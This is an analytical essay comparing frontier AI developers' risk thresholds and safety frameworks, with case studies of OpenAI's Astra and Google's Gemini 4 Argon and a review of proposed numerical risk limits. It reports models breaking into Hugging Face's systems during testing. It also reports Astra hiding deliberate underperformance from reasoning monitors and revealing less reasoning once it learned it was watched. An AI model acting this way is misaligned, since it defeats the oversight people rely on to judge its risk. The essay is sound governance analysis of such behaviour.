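The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their thresholds for intolerable risk, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the 16 original signatories came from several continents and included the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 countries had also committed to developing shared thresholds, but they still have no shared number.

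Most of the well-known developers published a safety framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It compared 12 of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that eight set conditions for halting development. Those from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not, although all four companies had agreed at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds.

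The table compares the top tiers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to make a new weapon | The model helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without people | The model has the minimum abilities needed for one of the main routes to severe harm |
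| Cyberattacks | No threshold | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human help | Same approach as for biological weapons |
| Loss of control | The model could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Partly covered by a category for AI that improves AI | Research abilities that could weaken society's control over AI risks |
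| Evidence | Analysis and argument, with no fixed tests | Test scores and expert judgement | "Early warning" tests, with alert levels set below the threshold |
| Safeguards | A strong case that neither misuse nor theft makes catastrophe much more likely (recommended for the whole industry) | Protections that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, starting during development | Protection against theft and misuse, supported by a written safety case |
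| When it must stop | It delays if it clearly leads its rivals, but makes no unconditional promise | Until it judges the safeguards sufficient | Until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, which can depend on rivals' models |

Other developers have used different kinds of line. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, defined its lines by outcomes. Meta would stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. If the model gave significant help but not enough to carry out the attack, Meta would not release it. The framework had no tier for loss of control. A Chinese framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 has "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" as early warnings. It comes closest to the Seoul wording because it requires developers to suspend work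 on a model that crosses a red line.

### The same ability in different tiers

Suppose three companies each had a model that could break into well-protected computer systems by itself. OpenAI would put it in its highest tier and require safeguards even for use by its own staff. Google would compare it with its critical level for cyberattacks. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks, so the model would reach a threshold there only if it also had some other dangerous ability. Anthropic could still have safeguards for the model, because it deals with many risks through its usage policy and other measures. But an outsider who knew only that one company's model had reached "no threshold" and another's had reached "Critical" could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which was more dangerous.

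The biological tiers are closer together. Anthropic's lower tier and OpenAI's "High" tier both concern models that help people with basic training make known weapons. The companies differ more over new weapons. A model that greatly speeds up a leading specialist's work on a new pathogen but cannot replace the specialist might be Critical at OpenAI but stay below Anthropic's upper tier. Anthropic also limits that tier to weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

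Even OpenAI's own documents use different risk categories. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework, because it thought the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not persuaded. He accepted that society would have to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thought OpenAI should still do its part. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI (2026) says this second document shows how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Signatories of the Code have to consider manipulation whether or not they think it is among the most severe risks.

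### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI has two tiers, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all uses in which the model could act through software tools. OpenAI therefore started to treat Astra as Critical before it was sure, which is a sensible use of a safety margin.

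The tests that followed became more realistic. Astra scored 100% on a public test with 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspected it remembered some of them from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two previously unknown flaws.

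OpenAI's experts then gave Astra real, widely used software to attack in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas about where to look. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a browser. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to try the official release. It succeeded in another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user account, it also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

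An outside company, Irregular, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model was Critical. Another developer could have chosen High on the same evidence, because OpenAI's published expert tests covered a browser and an operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, a word the framework leaves open to interpretation. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading even though it meant more safeguards and a later release.

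### From safeguards to release

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, an incident that did not involve Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI then kept its largest planned training run on hold while staff tested the new protections on smaller runs. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August.

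It also adopted one fairly precise stopping rule. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Unlike most risk tiers, this rule specifies what staff should do when they are unsure. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

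For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests and added separate systems that check conversations and can block answers. Another monitor looks for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions. OpenAI can also restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and it gives vetted security workers fewer restrictions. With that access, Astra completed 92% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, compared with 2.4% under the normal settings. The remaining risk therefore depends heavily on how well OpenAI vets these workers and how well they secure their accounts.

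OpenAI considered three kinds of catastrophe caused by misuse: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. It also considered what Astra might do without a malicious user. Staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, an advisory group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

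A nuclear regulator would want to know how often each of these catastrophes might happen. OpenAI's public summary of the internal report gives no frequencies, with or without the safeguards, but it does provide a lot of evidence about the safeguards. Four outside companies tried to get around them and found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found some, and it added protections against them. This is good evidence that misusing Astra has become harder, but it does not establish whether the remaining risk is 1 in 100 a year or 1 in 100,000. OpenAI's framework does not state which of these would be acceptable.

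### Can the monitors still see what the model is doing?

Like other recent models, Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI's monitors check this text for signs of trouble. According to the system card, Astra controls what it writes there much better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, which counts against the safeguards.

In a test, OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning detected nearly 100% of the cases from GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer than 11% of those from Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret.

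Developers assign tiers largely based on test results, so a model that hid its abilities could end up in too low a tier. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, and in other tests Astra respected security restrictions more often than its predecessor. But in one experiment, Astra revealed less of its reasoning as soon as it learned that a monitor was reading it, without being told to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every case in that experiment.

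The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had little time and did not test whether the model could evade monitors in practice. OpenAI reported the trend toward weaker monitoring in the summary at the start of the system card, but still judged the safeguards sufficient. Its framework has no rule for how much monitoring may weaken before OpenAI must delay a release.

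### Scores that stand in for risk

Many of the thresholds that developers use do contain numbers, but the numbers measure test performance. OpenAI placed Astra in the High tier for biological weapons on the strength of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge:

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
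| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that usually comes only with hands-on experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the thresholds are estimates of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, meaning one who does better than 80% of other experts. The 80% threshold is the score experts would get as a group if their most common answer to each question were used. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Counting them this way puts Astra above three thresholds instead of two.

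OpenAI treated the result as a reason for caution. It noted that studies of how much the model helps people in a real laboratory might change the conclusion. It also put the smaller GPT-6 Sol in the High tier, although its published scores passed only two of the thresholds. OpenAI therefore considers the scores but does not set the tier by them alone.

The thresholds are also less exact than they look. The 36.4% figure comes from 12 experts, so it depends heavily on how the best two or three happened to do. For the Critical tier, OpenAI used four newer tests of biological prediction. It found it difficult to set a threshold for most of them and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the Critical level on all four tests.

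Even an exact score would not be enough to determine the risk, which also depends on who can use the model, how many of them want to make a weapon and what else might stop them.

Refusal rates have a similar limitation, because they don't measure the share of attackers who fail. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. About 1 request in 12 still got past this layer of protection. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's other safeguards would stop some of them.

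The rate also depends on the questions. OpenAI tested Astra on biological requests taken from synthetic data, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) and real use. Astra handled 99.8% of the most severe requests safely. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that a version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. Both figures can be right, because the two organisations used different requests and marked the answers differently. A regulator who required "at least 95% refusals" would also have to specify which test to use.

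xAI went further and made such a rate its condition for release. Its August 2025 framework required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. For loss of control, it required them to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. These limits are clear and easy to check, which is a real advantage over words such as "sufficient". But suppose two models each answer 4% of the restricted questions, and one gives a novice's answers while the other gives an expert's. Both would pass, although the second could do far more harm.

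Anthropic has a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic defines doubling so that if the effective scale of AI development had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold a year. The threshold measures how quickly new dangers might appear, but not how likely they are to cause harm.

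### Google withholds Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and restrict who could use it (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Two weeks later, Google explained its approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). It also published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), which covers a trusted-access programme called Fairwind and an assessment of whether the model deliberately underperformed in tests.

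Under Google's framework, a model that reaches a misuse tier needs safeguards against misuse only if people outside the company can use it, so limiting access is a natural first step. Google may keep developing the model and using it internally without these safeguards, although it must still consider protecting it from theft. Google asks for further precautions when a model's research abilities make internal use risky.

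OpenAI's experience suggests this distinction may be too lenient for cyberattacks. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing and involved no malicious customer, so the safeguards OpenAI later introduced for Astra also apply to training and internal use. Withholding a model from the public prevents malicious customers from misusing it, but doesn't limit what the model might do on the developer's own computers.

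### How the lines have moved

Google has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the September 2025 version gave more detail about how Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, and narrowed the definitions of its critical levels to the threats that needed the strictest treatment. The April 2026 version added "tracked" levels for significant risks that appear before a model reaches a critical level. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels and the higher standard of security, but criticised the framework for relying on Google's internal judgement with little outside accountability.

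Google's current rules let it consider rivals' models when it judges the remaining risk of misuse. If other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own would add little risk. This is probably true of a single release, because an attacker could use the other model. But the acceptable level of risk then depends on the least careful competitor, whereas an aircraft manufacturer cannot justify a dangerous design by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one.

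OpenAI introduced a related exception in its April 2025 rewrite. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI presented the rewrite as stricter overall, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

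A review titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and better on the risk that a model might misbehave inside the company. Its main criticism was that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked, which made the framework a weak commitment. The Astra release supports both the praise and the criticism. The framework led OpenAI to impose burdensome restrictions on its own research, but it did not state how confident the company's leaders had to be before they approved the release. OpenAI plans to revise the framework again because it considers it too narrow for the models it expects to build.

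Anthropic made the largest change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released a third version, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow them regardless of what its competitors do.

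Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI development moves, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has some force, because a pause by one company would not remove its rivals' models from the market. But every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies each release a model that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each can reasonably say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place, yet together they create a yearly risk of about 5%, which perhaps none of them would have accepted alone. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul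 commitments, which make no exception for what competitors do.

In return, Anthropic promised to be more open about the risks it takes. Every three to six months, it publishes a report that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. These reports could show the public that a risk is too high, but they would not oblige Anthropic to stop.

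Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. Anthropic would then delay development and release until it could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risk. It expects that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether such conditions apply.

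## What numerical tiers have been proposed for AI?

Researchers have proposed several numbers for AI risk tiers, but few set a maximum probability of harm. Most are test scores or measures of how much a model helps an attacker, and the figures that combine probability with damage mainly illustrate a method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report from September, still describes the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Its example is "meaningful uplift", which reflects a real worry about biological weapons but is too vague to enforce consistently.

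### Limits that inform a decision

Koessler and colleagues don't propose a number. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and for now only as one of several considerations in a company's release decisions. Crossing a risk threshold need not block a release. It could instead require the company to run extra tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. An unreliable risk estimate would then influence the decision without determining it.

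A known limit also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. One proposed remedy is to have separate assessors estimate the risk at each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that it is harder for any one assessor to steer the overall estimate.

A regulator has to define what a risk limit covers before choosing its level. A 12-month period would fit the business year but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Harm from a model can occur anywhere in the world, so the limit probably needs to apply worldwide. It should also measure added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

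Other industries offer AI regulators little guidance on what level of risk to accept, because the levels accepted elsewhere vary so widely. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the annual probability that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

### Two figures from Berkeley

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend thresholds in eight categories: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy, manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Nearly all the thresholds are stated in words rather than numbers. For example, a model crosses the cyberattack threshold if it can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks. The main numbers appear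 in case studies of weapons and deception.

Raman and colleagues propose treating a model as intolerable if it adds at least 25 percentage points to the chance that an attempted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack succeeds. Developers would estimate this with uplift studies, in which some participants plan an attack with the model and others have only the internet. If any part of the estimate's uncertainty range reaches the threshold, the developer should repeat the study with more people. Raman and colleagues chose 25 points to leave a margin before a model could bring a novice up to the level of an expert.

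The figure is still very permissive. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 25% would fall just below it. If one group made a serious attempt every ten years, that model would add 2.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack, far more than the yearly chance of a disaster that nuclear regulators tolerate.

Applying the figure only to the separate stages of an attack would also be risky. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a model raises the chance of success at each from 70% to 94%. The chance of success at each stage rises by less than 25 points, but the chance of completing all five rises from 17% to 73%.

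For deception, Raman and colleagues consider it intolerable if a model can distinguish tests from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that its goals match its developer's. A model that guessed would be right half the time. One that does better could behave well only during tests, or hide its abilities during them, which would make many of its other test results untrustworthy.

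This is an early warning, which Raman and colleagues call preliminary. A sufficiently deceptive model could also answer these questions at random and keep scoring 50%. A model that was only guessing would score 60% or more on a 100-question test about 3% of the time, and more often on a shorter test. Like most of the scores in company frameworks, 60% doesn't measure how likely any particular harm is.

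### From a risk tolerance to a budget

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts by setting a risk tolerance, a level of risk that developers must not exceed, preferably expressed as the probability of a given amount of damage over a given period. Where damage is hard to measure, the paper proposes putting a probability on a described event instead, for example a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

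Developers then turn the tolerance into pairs of measurable indicators. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, measures how dangerous the model may be, and a key control indicator measures how well its safeguards work. If the model reaches a certain score, its safeguards must reach a matching level. If they can't, development stops until they can.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example using Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. If a model scores 60%, its developer must meet the third level on a scale of protection against theft, to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. The risk tolerance, the score and the protection depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. In practice, developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so Campos and colleagues expect developers to stay within the tolerance mostly by limiting what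 their models can do.

The best models had reached about 93% on Cybench by July 2026, so the test can no longer separate a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. A developer whose threshold is only a test score would have to argue again about how much danger to accept. If it had also stated a risk tolerance, it could choose a harder test and keep the same limit on harm, but somebody would have to work out which score on the new test corresponds to a 1% chance of that damage. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts, and acknowledge that this link is still difficult to establish.

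They also describe the tolerance as a risk budget, which a developer can divide among different abilities. Suppose its whole budget is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a certain disaster. It might allow 6 in 10,000 for cyberattacks, 3 in 10,000 for biological weapons and 1 in 10,000 for everything else. If it wanted to release a much better programming model that used up 8 in 10,000, it would have to improve its safeguards or cut the other risks to a combined 2 in 10,000.

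In an Oxford memo, Caputo and colleagues contrast such a budget, which lets companies choose their own safeguards, with safeguards prescribed by a regulator. In one deliberately arbitrary example, a method of training a model to refuse requests costs $500,000 and cuts the dangerous help people can get from it by 10%. A company with a budget could compare this method with other measures, and outside auditors could check whether its choices had reduced the risk enough.

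The budget rewards companies for overestimating how well their safeguards work. If a company estimates that a filter removes 90% of a risk but it removes only 50%, the remaining risk is five times what the company reports. Prescribed safeguards don't depend on each company's estimate, and the memo suggests that protection against theft may be worth requiring regardless of cost.

The memo's safety margins widen in higher tiers, but it doesn't give their sizes. For instance, a scheme could have one line at 1 in 100,000 a year and a more serious one at 1 in 10,000. A regulator might require estimates to be below half of the first line and below a fifth of the second. A model with an estimated risk of 5 in 100,000 a year would then fail at the second line despite being below it, because the limit with the margin would be 2 in 100,000.

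### A common minimum for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal so far. It proposes a minimum that would apply to every company, though each could be stricter. It estimates the yearly harm from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage each successful attack does.

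They apply this to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. For phishing, they assume that criminals already make 80 million attempts a year and that public access to the model would add 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of these succeed and each costs the victim $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. Ten kinds of attack together add $67.9 billion a year.

Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, a figure they borrow from the California and New York laws. To get below it, Anthropic would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if anybody could use the model. The result depends on who can use the model and on how much cybercrime there would be without AI, for which they take a central estimate of $500 billion a year and a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion:

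| Access to the model | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Online, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
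| The developer's staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Vetting makes a very large difference to these estimates, but only because Anterola and colleagues assume that it works. They chose the figures for how many attackers would get through, and call them targets for auditors to check. They also leave out any help AI gives defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the harm from the simpler kinds of attack, the central estimate for public access would fall to $30.7 billion, still far above the reference level.

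A more serious problem is that the $1 billion line can't distinguish the model with the new ability from an older one that could not complete a complex attack by itself. By the same calculation, the older model would add $49.9 billion a year, mostly through small frauds, so the line would rule out public access to both. The line also differs from the $1 billion figure in the laws, which refers to damage from a single incident.

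Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on the dollar figure. A model reaches the lowest tier if it can complete the whole attack within a fixed number of attempts and a fixed amount of computation. No model did this before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its High tier, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview.

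This threshold is much easier to check than an estimate of worldwide damage, but luck can still decide the result. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. To keep one lucky success from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they chose, one success always puts it above zero, so the requirement has no effect. A regulator could fix this by requiring more attempts and a minimum rate, such as 5%.

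Another 2026 proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, explains how to turn a threshold written in words into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. It does not propose a numerical limit. Analysts can quantify more of a threshold when it is more specific.

### Biological weapons and AI research

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that they could not yet set a threshold. No available test covers a whole attack, has broad outside validation and is still hard enough to separate the best models. They also lacked expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage. They do describe a possible threshold, which would apply if the analysis gave at least a 10% chance that a model doubled an attacker's probability of success. The improvement would have to come at the hardest stages, such as obtaining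 materials or delivering the weapon, because models already help a great deal with planning.

For AI that speeds up AI research, the rate they propose is progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. They derived it from the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 speed for "several months", and Anthropic's to a year of progress at double speed. Three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double speed produces 24, so each adds 12 months' worth beyond the normal amount.

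A capability index combines many tests to measure progress. Anthropic's models gained 16 points on it in the 134 days before Mythos Preview was announced. An earlier 16-point gain had taken 357 days, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, which is well below the threshold.

A developer could make a great deal of progress without reaching this threshold. A year at four times the normal speed would produce 36 extra months of progress, three times the amount needed to reach the threshold in a short burst at five times the speed. Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum that all three leading companies could accept, so they chose the version that takes the most acceleration to reach. Also limiting the total extra progress over a year would close this gap.

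### A hypothetical tier calculation

None of these proposals follows one model from a baseline probability to a tier. The following example does, using invented numbers. Suppose that, without a new model, a certain kind of attack that would kill 1,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The model would raise that chance by half, but its safeguards would remove 90% of the increase.

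Added risk without safeguards: 10^-3 × 50% = 5 × 10^-4

Added risk with safeguards: 5 × 10^-4 × 10% = 5 × 10^-5

If the line for intolerable added risk is 10^-4, or 1 in 10,000 a year, the model starts above it and ends below it. Its risk is intolerable absent safeguards, and the developer may release it with them. But the result changes if the baseline is different:

| Baseline per year | Added risk without safeguards | Added risk with safeguards | Tier |
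|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 (1 in 100) | 5 × 10^-3 | 5 × 10^-4 | Intolerable even with safeguards |
| 10^-3 (1 in 1,000) | 5 × 10^-4 | 5 × 10^-5 | Intolerable absent safeguards |
| 10^-5 (1 in 100,000) | 5 × 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-7 | Below the line without safeguards |

The model and its safeguards are the same in every row, so the baseline alone decides the tier. The model belongs in the middle tier if the baseline is between 2 in 10,000 and 2 in 1,000. That range is only tenfold because the safeguards reduce the added risk tenfold. Anyone who doesn't know the baseline to within a factor of ten can't be sure which tier is right. Even the estimate of worldwide cybercrime, which happens constantly, has a tenfold range.

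Better safeguards make the baseline less important. If they removed 99% of the added risk, the middle tier would cover a hundredfold range of baselines, from 2 in 10,000 to 2 in 100. A developer that can't determine how likely an attack is can therefore partly compensate with stronger protection, as long as it can show that the protection works. If the original safeguards removed only 80% of the added risk, the model in the middle row would be exactly at the threshold.

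The result depends as much on the threshold as on the baseline. The assumed threshold of 10^-4 matches the level at which a British authority considered accidents with 1,000 deaths unacceptable in the transport of dangerous substances, according to the survey cited by Koessler and colleagues. The Swiss equivalent for fixed installations and tunnels was 10^-9. Under the Swiss threshold, the model's risk would be intolerable in all three rows, even with its safeguards.

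In the example, the line applies only to the risk the model adds. In the middle row, the total risk with safeguards is just over 1 in 1,000 a year, more than ten times the line, but nearly all of that risk existed before the model. If the line applied to total risk, it would rule out even a model that added none.

### One model, one company or all models together?

A limit for each model is the easiest to check, because a developer can test its own model without knowing what its competitors are doing. But if 20 models on the market each add a separate risk of 5 in 100,000 a year, as in the middle row, together they add about 1 in 1,000. That total is ten times the limit, although every model is below it.

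The risks may also overlap. If the same few groups would carry out the attack with whichever model they could get, 20 similar models might add little more risk than one. The total could be anywhere from 5 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, so a regulator can't find it by adding up the developers' estimates.

A model's added risk also depends on whether the baseline includes rivals' models, as Google's framework allows. If it does, a model no more dangerous than its rivals adds almost no risk. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope. If each new model were allowed to raise the chance of an attack by 10% above the level created by existing models, the chance would be nearly seven times as high after 20 releases. They object most strongly to such comparisons for models that anybody can download, because the developer can't withdraw those models.

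A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI's High tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Similar models would then each count for the full added risk, which overstates the total if the same attackers would use any of them. Overstating the risk is the safer mistake, but it could keep a model off the market even though withholding it would prevent very little harm.

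A limit on each company's total risk would prevent a developer from spreading risk over many models that each stay just below a per-model limit. It would also let the developer trade one risk for another. The US space industry made a similar change for rocket launches when it replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and explosions with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which allows about the same total.

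Even if each company has a risk limit, the total risk can still grow with the number of companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. With three companies, the caps reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. If the three companies' risks were equal and independent, a 40% total would mean about 16% each. A fourth company with the same cap would then raise the total to about 49%.

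The public is exposed to all models at once, and Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all companies collectively. Campos and colleagues likewise define risk tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, but don't explain how to divide it among developers. A regulator could copy aviation regulators, who assumed that an aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit. If the regulator assumed 20 models, a total limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would leave 5 in a million for each. The hypothetical model in the middle row would then be at ten times its share, so its safeguards would have to remove 99% of the added risk instead of 90%.

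## Why can AI risk not be measured like a failure rate?

A limit of 5 in a million per year for each model is useful only if somebody can check whether a model meets it. Aviation and nuclear engineers check their limits by calculating a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. AI developers can't do this, because nobody knows how to divide a language model into parts whose failures would predict a disaster. They rely instead on tests, experiments with people, expert estimates and a short record of incidents. These give useful evidence about some dangers, especially cyberattacks, but nobody has yet used them to reliably estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe.

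### What a clean test record proves

If a system fails in a share p of all trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible is about 3 divided by the number of trials:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Showing that a system meets aviation's rate of one in a billion would take about 3 billion trials without a failure, or about 4.7 billion if one failure occurred.

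Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft computer that fails once in a billion 10-hour flights. Engineers would have to run one copy for an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Even if engineers fixed bugs along the way, Butler and Finelli estimated from data on six programs that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. This is why aviation regulators ask for a rigorous development process for software instead of a failure rate.

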